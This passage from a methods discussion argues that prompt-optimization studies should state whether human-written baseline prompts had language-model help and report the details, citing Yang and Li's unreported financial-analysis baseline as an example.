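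Forbidding prompt writers to use a language model would measure more clearly what people can write on their own. But it would exclude the way many developers work, since more of the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* had prompts drafted with a model's help than prompts written by hand alone. It would also mean that only the optimizer had a language model to work with. Both kinds of baseline are useful, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which one a comparison uses.

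A writer who "used AI" may have had a chatbot comment on the wording, which adds no test results, or had an agent run thousands of rollouts on the target model and do all the selection. Researchers should therefore report which model helped, whether it saw labelled examples or failures, how many calls it made to the target model, and who chose the final prompt. Yang and Li's paper gives none of these details for its hand-written prompt, so the prompt's score of 0.6685 on financial analysis could reflect a person working alone or one who edited a model's draft.
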